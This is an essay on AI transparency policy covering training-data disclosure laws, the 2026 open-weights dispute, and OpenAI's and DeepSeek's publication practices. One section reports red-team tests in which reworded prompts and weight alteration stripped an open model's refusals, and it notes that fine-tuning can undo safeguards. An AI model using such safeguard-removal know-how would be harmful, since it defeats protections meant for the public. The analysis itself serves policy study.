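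The data collection dates are more useful to researchers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief that lists "benchmark contamination", the presence of test questions in the training data, among the things undisclosed data can hide. If a developer stopped collecting data in June and someone wrote a new test in September, the model cannot have learned the answers from that data. A summary with an end date would let anyone check this without access to the datasets. OpenAI's starting date of around 2018 does not help with this check.

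Synthetic data is harder to assess from outside. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they used it, but the item on synthetic data does not require them to name the model that generated it. A model can acquire traits from the model that generated its training data, as in the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A reader who knew only that the training data was partly synthetic would therefore not know which other model's traits to look for.

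### Orr's criticism and the case for coarse facts

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, published in October, Orr (2026) argues that even a much more detailed summary might leave out what matters most. He finds the early disclosures vague and calls them "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. But his main objection is that a list of contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them, and without the reasons it is hard to contest the choice.

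Orr's best example is web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect pages for training, and outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or choose which to fetch first. Research on other crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A summary can accurately describe the data as "public web pages" without revealing any such bias. Orr also argues that people build datasets by trial and error but tend to document the process as a series of orderly steps, so readers don't learn which decisions could have gone another way.

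AB 2013 does require developers to give some of these reasons, since they must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. A developer could probably answer both questions by saying it wanted to improve the model. Orr's criticism therefore applies more to developers' answers than to the topics the law lists.

Supporters of the laws reply that people can use facts without knowing the reasons behind them. Someone with a nut allergy needs to know that a cake contains nuts, not why the baker added them. Blankvoort and colleagues name three such groups: copyright holders who want to know whether developers respected their wishes, privacy watchdogs looking for sensitive data, and researchers who study what goes into language models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology adds businesses that could be liable for the data a model was trained on. For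 example, a financial adviser may need to know whether an analytical tool was trained on confidential market information.

This is a good reason to require summaries, but it doesn't justify vague ones. A cake label that listed only "plant and animal products" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone with an allergy. The reply also doesn't answer Orr's point about accountability, since a person who learns that a dataset includes their work still doesn't know who decided to use it or why.

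A law requiring developers to give reasons for their choices would face an additional obstacle in the United States. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content. According to the brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the court distinguished a company's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, from its opinions about those policies and reasons for them, which are different in kind. California's supporters defend AB 2013 by arguing that it requires only plain facts. The more a law required developers to justify their choices, as Orr would like, the harder it would be to make that argument.

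## The 2026 dispute over releasing model weights

California and the EU require developers to describe their training data, but neither requires them to publish a model's weights. In July 2026, a dispute broke out in the United States over whether developers should remain free to publish weights. Chinese open-weight models had become nearly as capable as the best American closed models, and some people were discussing a ban on the Chinese models.

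### The July letter and the case for release

On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations, including Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, had signed the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open weights on safety grounds.

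Much of the case for release concerns cost and control. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, run it on its own computers and keep its data there. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and Airbnb has paid the models' developers nothing.

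In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that closed models serve some users badly. These include people whose sensitive records must stay on the premises, people without a reliable internet connection, and people who speak languages that large developers neglect.

A downloaded model also stays as it is. The owner of a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it, and customers have no say. Researchers who use closed models face the same problem. If they have the weights, they can examine and retrain a model without asking its developer.

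The signatories also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this concentration of power the clearest reason to favour open models. Her argument would hold even if open models were neither cheaper nor safer, because if three or four companies owned every capable model, they would decide who could use one and for what.

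The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model and compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to trusted organisations because of its hacking ability.

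*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts in tests on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into one attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, which would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. All the tests took place in isolated environments.

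GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request differently, and 92% of the time when they used another simple technique. After they altered the weights to weaken its refusals, it complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut refusals from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. The techniques failed on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, so the comparison is partly between two ways of releasing a model, which is the difference that worries Anthropic.

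### The case against release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people it most needs to stop will keep the old one.

Safeguards are also easy to lose. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can often undo a model's refusals. Most attackers don't need to know how to do this, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result. Developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. A company can even weaken safeguards by accident when it trains a model on harmless data for its own purposes.

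A developer that releases a model's weights cannot see what people do with the model. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, but a developer can do neither when people run a downloaded model themselves. This also makes the harm hard to measure afterwards, since investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

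Z.ai has accepted much of this case in the framework its staff wrote with Tse and others at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits the danger. Ahmed (2026) makes the same point about GLM-5.3 in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But Anthropic's $20.40 experiment used the smaller Flash version, so the obstacle may be smaller than the cost of the full model suggests.

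### Harm compared with what?

Both sides can agree on these facts and still disagree about how much harm a release would do. The usual measure is *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools. Suppose attackers would cause 100 serious breaches next year without a new open model and 110 with it. The marginal risk is 10 breaches. If there would be only 60 breaches in a world without any AI tools, someone who used that world as the baseline would blame the new model for 50.

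How alarming GLM-5.3 looks depends on which model it is compared with. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August on Z.ai's own figures comparing it with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model for vetted organisations. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests in which the security company Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

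| GLM-5.3 compared with | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, its open predecessor | Tasks in which the model took full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | Complete attacks in 410 attempts (Anthropic) | 50 | 56 |
| Mythos 5 | Score on ExploitBench (Z.ai) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Multi-stage attacks completed, in tests that were not identical (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 |

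The second and third rows use the same benchmark, yet GLM-5.3 scores 12% in one and 54.4% in the other. The figures probably measure different things. Results for another open model, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), show that ExploitBench records several milestones on the way to a working attack. Anthropic's figure includes only complete attacks.

Most attackers can't use Mythos, so their realistic alternative to GLM-5.3 is a closed model with its safeguards on. If those safeguards hold as well as they did in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what these attackers can do, even though it trails the best closed models. The argument that GLM-5.3 adds little risk is stronger if attackers would otherwise use conventional security tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find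 many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. However, an attack also requires exploiting the flaw, which is harder and is mostly what Anthropic's tests measured.

### A lead of a few months

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models at hacking tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had estimated that GLM-5.3's predecessor was four to seven months behind, and had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

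A shorter gap weakens the case for withholding any one model. If another developer will soon publish a similar model, keeping the weights private only delays the harm, and it denies honest users the model in the meantime.

Defenders can also use the same gap to prepare. Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Suppose a software company takes 90 days to repair a flaw and its customers take another 60 days to install the repair. If an equally capable open model arrives ten months after the closed one, customers will have installed the repair long before. If it arrives after four months (about 120 days), attackers have about 30 days to find and use the flaw. A delay can therefore prevent considerable harm in the short run if people use it to make repairs, even if it prevents little in the long run.

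Tse and colleagues also warn that releases whose marginal risk looks acceptable can together add up to a large increase in risk. If ten models in a row were approved, each raising expected harm by 5% over the previous one, the total would rise by 63%.

### Commercial interests

Most of those who took a public position had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when thousands of companies run their own models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for running them. DoorDash, another signatory, uses free models to save money. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good threatens its prices. Ahmed notes that when Anthropic published its report, it was planning to sell shares to the public.

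The positions of OpenAI and Google are harder to determine, because both signed the letter but keep their strongest models closed. Signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything. Fortune asked whether such support for open models was genuine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president later gave a warning about GLM-5.3.

Z.ai argues that a few closed developers should not own the tools of cyber defence. It has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells access to its models as well as giving away the weights.

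These interests are a reason to look for evidence from sources without a commercial stake. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3's abilities broadly matched Anthropic's, although CAISI is part of a government that wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. This agreement supports Anthropic's account of what the model can do, but whether the weights should have been released also depends on how much people value cheap access and spreading power.

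### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published a report on their seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report objects to the models' Chinese origin rather than to open weights. It concludes that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the best, and that no American open-weight model combines all three.

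The chairmen therefore want more American open models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes their proposal for a national initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these measures would stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3, so the report and Anthropic largely address different dangers.

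The chairmen compare Chinese models to Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later could likewise take years and cost billions.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb has already downloaded. But a downloaded model may still have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and companies still rely on its developer for the next version. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, which is substantial work but far less than rebuilding a national phone network.

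### Staged release and testing

Developers can also give access in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2 in 2019. The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model, but repairs can take months. The delay also didn't produce safeguards that could withstand Anthropic's tests.

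Anthropic wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors, and wants developers to put safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills. The July letter also supports testing, but calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is workable for a closed model, because the developer can restrict access once harm appears, but a release of open weights can't be undone by the time harm has been demonstrated. But a government that acts on predictions will sometimes block a model that would have done little harm, and nobody will be able to show that the decision was wrong.

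The framework by Tse and colleagues tries to settle such decisions in advance. It weighs where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope with the damage. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or only to vetted researchers or approved users.
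- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation.

The framework's most useful requirement is that developers judge an open model by what it could do after someone has tampered with it. Suppose a model helps with 2 of 100 dangerous tasks when its safeguards are in place, and with 40 once someone has removed them. A developer that keeps the weights private and well guarded can base its decision mainly on the first figure, but one that publishes them has to use the second. By this standard, GLM-5.3's refusal of openly malicious requests matters very little.

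Tse and colleagues consider it more durable to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because later training can't simply reactivate knowledge the model never had. But users can still supply the missing information. The method may also work less well for hacking than for biology, since the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

The framework leaves the choice of zone to overall judgement, so a cautious developer and an eager one could classify the same model differently. Its example of responsible staged release is GLM-5.3, a product of one of the two organisations that wrote the framework.

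### What the weights leave out

The July letter describes open-weight models as ones anyone can inspect and lists transparency among their benefits. Someone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, but the letter does not call for developers to publish training data, code or rewards. One signatory is SpaceX, which now develops Grok, the model at the centre of the lawsuit against California's law on training-data summaries.

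The House report shows how little weights reveal about a model's origins. It alleges that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. The letter defends distillation as a common technique and calls for the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models, but Yeni Şafak describes evidence from outside the weights: federal investigators had identified proxy networks and fraudulent accounts that developers used to collect the outputs. Weights don't record the training texts or which models wrote them.

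Even two sets of weights from the same developer don't show how a model was trained. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights are also public. Anyone with enough storage could subtract one model from the other and get the exact change in every weight that the two have in common. The result would not show which examples or rewards Z.ai used, or whether the company intended to improve the model's hacking ability or did so as a side effect of teaching it to write code.

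## Publishing methods: from OpenAI's founding promise to proposed public rights

An outsider would need Z.ai's *methods* to learn how GLM-5.3 got its hacking skills. Methods are the knowledge that goes into making a model: its architecture, training code, data selection, reward design and settings. Leading developers used to publish much of this. OpenAI's documents show how its practice changed.

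### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI started as a non-profit, reasoning in its founding announcement that an organisation with no need to make money could work for everyone rather than for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and to share any patents with the world. It did not promise to require publication, and it made no promises about training data or weights.

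A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in an email to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing everything would help with recruitment.

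OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights because it was concerned that people might use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others or send spam (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May it published a version with 345 million weights and gave two larger versions to selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits.

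OpenAI released the full weights that November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. By then the delay no longer kept the model from determined people. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, and that two graduate students with no background in language modelling had done so in August.

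OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020 but disclosed much less about GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers test results and safety work at length but explains very little about how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware and computing power it used, and how it built the dataset and trained the model. It cited competition and safety but did not say which reason applied to which detail. Knowing the model's size, for example, would help a rival estimate costs but would be of little use to a spammer.

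Even the report's most technical result leaves out a key number. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller runs. The graph sets GPT-4's computing power to 1. Readers can see that the prediction worked, but not how much computing power any point on the curve represents.

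For later models, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI spread its documentation across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

OpenAI published open weights again in August 2025. Its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents two models, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and describes their architecture in some detail. OpenAI also released the tokenizer and code for running the models. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to check that the model would not become highly dangerous. It argued that open models help researchers, smaller organisations and poorer countries. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, adds that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history".

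The training code and datasets stayed private, as UNU's *OpenAI's Strategic Shift* notes. OpenAI described the data as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It said the later training consisted of a round of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The announcement explains why OpenAI released the weights but not why it withheld the training code and datasets.

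In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of a kind that developers usually keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict the company's own code after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced major results in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

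Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on such measurements and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He accepts that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent. OpenAI, which in 2023 cited safety as a reason to withhold information, now cites it as a reason to publish some.

The figures reveal results but not methods. The post attributes the fast progress of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, but doesn't describe the research. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the code is private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure and thinks it had a real downside for OpenAI, but notes that the measure doesn't account for anything after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals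 internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent figures from other developers.

### DeepSeek-R1's published recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI had launched a similar model, o1, in September 2024 but said little about its training. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a longer version in September 2025.

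At the centre is a form of reinforcement learning called *group relative policy optimisation*:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A simple program rewards each answer for a correct result and for following the required format.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

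Suppose one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Older procedures usually needed a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. This one uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

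DeepSeek first applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any examples of reasoning. In the January paper, the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further rounds of training. It released the weights but not the full training data or the training code. The *Nature* version gave more detail about the settings and data, and reported a cost of about $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the pretrained model.

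Others soon reproduced the basic effect. TinyZero, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, used the approach to teach a model with 3 billion weights to solve a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing.

Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published procedure to a pretrained model with 32 billion weights. It scored 30 on the competition problems, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for the same starting model. They reached 50 only after making several changes, such as skipping questions for which the answers in the group were all right or all wrong. They published these changes, with their code and data, in a paper on a system called DAPO. Hugging Face's Open R1 project set out to rebuild the missing data and code. It matched one of DeepSeek's smaller models by training on answers R1 had written, which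 is much easier than repeating R1's reinforcement learning.

A published method can therefore spread an idea without including enough detail for others to reproduce the result. A law that required developers to "publish the method" would have to specify whether they must include that detail.

### Possible grounds for a public claim

Human rights law offers one basis for such a duty. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which binds the states that have ratified it, contains a similar right. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant interpreted this right in General Comment 25, counting scientific knowledge itself among the benefits and calling for public access to the findings and data of state-funded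 research.

This is a strong argument for publishing the methods of models built with public money. It is weaker against private developers, because the covenant binds states, which would first have to pass a law. Governments could also reply that people already share in the benefits when they use a chatbot, much as Sutskever argued in his email. The United States, where many leading developers are based, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

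Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their scientific work, but the committee said in an earlier comment that this protection covers human authors, not companies. An AI company therefore can't invoke it to defend trade secrets, though it may have property rights under national law, as xAI claims in California.

Patent law suggests a bargain in which an inventor gets up to 20 years of exclusive rights in return for a description that would let a skilled person make and use the invention. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 would clearly fail to meet this standard of description. DeepSeek's paper comes much closer, although the ByteDance team's first result suggests that even skilled readers needed more information than the paper gave.

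However, a developer that never applies for a patent has not broken the patent bargain. It relies on trade secret law, which protects it against theft but not against rivals who discover the same method independently. This protection can last indefinitely without publication. To make disclosure a duty, lawmakers would have to change trade secret law, for instance by limiting how long a training method can count as a trade secret. Offering exclusive rights in return for disclosure could make it harder for others to build on published methods. If DeepSeek had patented its procedure, the ByteDance team might have needed permission to improve it.

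The public origin of training data is another possible ground for public rights. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, so the public supplied both the text and the quality control. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of this, in which programmers who use commercial coding agents give the companies valuable training data through their corrections and feedback, even if they are working on open-source software.

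But contributing data does not obviously entitle people to the methods. They could just as reasonably ask for payment, free access to the model or the removal of their work. An illustrator who objects to AI training would gain nothing from published methods that helped more companies train on her drawings. The fact that people contributed data supports disclosing the data more directly than it supports disclosing the training code.

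Finally, large systems give their owners power over other people. In a 1989 essay on military technology, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions" (quoted in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*). By that standard, the public needs to know what a system can do, what its owner plans and what the owner has trained it to favour. A technique that halves the cost of training is barely relevant to most public decisions.

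A Future of Life Institute response to Bostrom's work makes a similar distinction between technical information, such as papers and source code, and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. Rewards don't fit neatly into either category. The reward that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins was technical, but a similar reward could make a model favour a product or a political party. If power is the reason for disclosure, the public has a better claim to the reward design than to the rest of the training method.

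### Bostrom's short run and long run

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific insights. He expected mostly good effects in the short run. Any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up, so publishing existing work spreads the benefits at little cost.

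Over a longer period, a legal duty to publish could reduce research, because companies would earn less from ideas they had to give away. Bostrom lists several incentives that would remain. Copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start. Companies also need to do their own research to understand other people's, and they can profit from things that become more valuable as an idea spreads, as a software firm does when it gives away a program and sells support. Talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. Openness would also reduce duplicated work. He concludes that the overall effect of a compulsory rule is unclear, but that a developer that voluntarily publishes basic research probably speeds up progress.

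argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a July 2026 blog post, argues that secrecy is already holding the field back. Its main evidence is that high-quality models for the image dataset ImageNet went from something only Google could train to something people could build on a desktop computer in less than a year, because researchers shared code and data and competed on the same tests. This shows that open research can cut costs quickly, but not that companies would keep paying for very expensive training runs if they had to share what they learned.

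Bostrom is most concerned about the last stage of a race to build extremely capable AI. Published methods would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose the leader needs six months to make a new system safe. With a nine-month lead, it can pause to do the work, but if publication has cut the lead to three months, a less careful rival will overtake it during the pause. A smaller lead would also make it harder for the leader to accept safety measures that make its system slower or less capable.

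Bostrom's own partial reply is that if the dangerous stage is far away, anything published now would have spread by then anyway. This was more reassuring in 2017 than it is today. In his post, Pachocki considers a burst of AI-driven advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027 and doubts that safety research will keep up. Bostrom's reply still works for older methods, but much less well for a leading developer's newest ones.

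Openness might also ease the race between AI developers, because competitors who expect to share in the results have less reason to cut corners. But they would have to trust that the openness will last, and Bostrom notes that a developer's commitment is not credible if it can stop being open whenever it likes. OpenAI's history supports this point. A law would be harder to abandon than a company's policy, although it would bind only developers within its jurisdiction.

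Another benefit of openness, in Bostrom's view, is that it makes a single group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. But if everyone has the same algorithms, advantage depends more on computing power and data, so those who are already wealthy tend to have more influence.

Publishing methods poses a less immediate risk of misuse than publishing weights, because someone who has only a method must still train a model. But that obstacle shrinks as training gets cheaper, and a published method can't be recalled. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between types of information. He thinks developers should share safety techniques as long as this doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favours openness about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

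### What a method is worth without computing power

The objection that most people could not use a published method is partly right. Tan and colleagues point out that training a modern model takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Other large companies would therefore be the first to benefit if a leading developer published its method.

Better methods can reduce the computing power needed, though. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company matched a leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, at a cost of around $500,000. A university could afford that, but probably not 50 times as much. So the methods that would most help people with little computing power are the ones a company has the strongest commercial reason to keep secret.

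People can also benefit from knowing a method without training a model themselves. Someone who knew that a developer had penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, as Google once did by accident, would know to be suspicious if the reasoning never mentioned any.

### Should scale trigger the duty?

A duty to publish methods could be limited to the largest models. Two laws already use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, to decide which developers face extra obligations. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

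A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count. These estimates use the developers' published figures:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | 0.004% |
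| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

These laws mainly make developers publish information about safety. SB 53 requires the larger companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When developers release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions, and the larger companies must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may black out trade secrets. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk cover testing, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity. Neither law requires developers to publish a model's architecture, training code or rewards.

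Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep unpublished documentation for regulators that covers their methods, including the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. The requirement applies even to models trained with well under 10²⁵ operations, though many open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Regulators must protect any trade secrets in the documentation they receive.

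A compute threshold has practical advantages for a duty to publish methods. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and small companies, which are the most vulnerable to being copied, would be exempt. But the threshold would miss some important methods. R1's training fell well below both thresholds by the estimate above, though its recipe was among the most influential of 2025. The threshold misses more as training becomes more efficient. Magic's figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro Base took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold, and that Magic matched it with less than 2% of that threshold.

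The right trigger for a duty to publish depends on the reason for the duty. If the reason is the owner's power over people, the number of users or the company's revenue is a better guide than training compute, since a model trained with little compute can still serve a billion people. If the reason is public money, the duty should cover a small university model too. Compute fits best when the concern is dangerous capability, but publishing the method is also hardest to defend in that case.

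### Four proposals

Tan and colleagues propose that governments fund open AI instead of relying on companies to provide it. They want universal access, publicly accountable institutions, commitments from private companies, and public money for data, training and running models. Public funding avoids disputes over trade secrets because the funder can require publication from the start. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the open-source definition asks for. However, it credits a Swiss public consortium with releasing a national model's weights, data and training code.

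Tan and colleagues call the quality of Europe's public models unremarkable next to Qwen or DeepSeek, even though OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. That is about 300 times what Gensyn used to train Open-1B. Critics also expect public projects to be slow and prone to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that governments already spend money on AI which they could direct better. GPS and the internet show that public projects can succeed, but publishing a public model's methods would still not reveal those of the leading companies.

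Public computing power would help more people use available methods. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, lets researchers run experiments on the internals of open-weight models without owning the hardware. California's SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state funds it. Such projects answer the objection that methods are useless to people without GPUs, but they don't require anyone to publish their methods.

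A requirement to publish methods after a delay would apply to private developers while leaving them a head start. OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights after nine months, and patent offices publish applications after 18 months. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months, but a developer could still lose a cost advantage by publishing its methods after two years, because rivals can match a model's abilities without knowing how to build it as cheaply.

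Old methods can also stay valuable for a long time. With a two-year delay, OpenAI would have had to publish GPT-4's methods in March 2025. Mowshowitz reads the company's perplexity figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI may therefore still have been using some of GPT-4's methods at that deadline. A sensible rule might set short delays for rewards and data selection, which help explain a model's behaviour, and longer ones for techniques that mainly save money.

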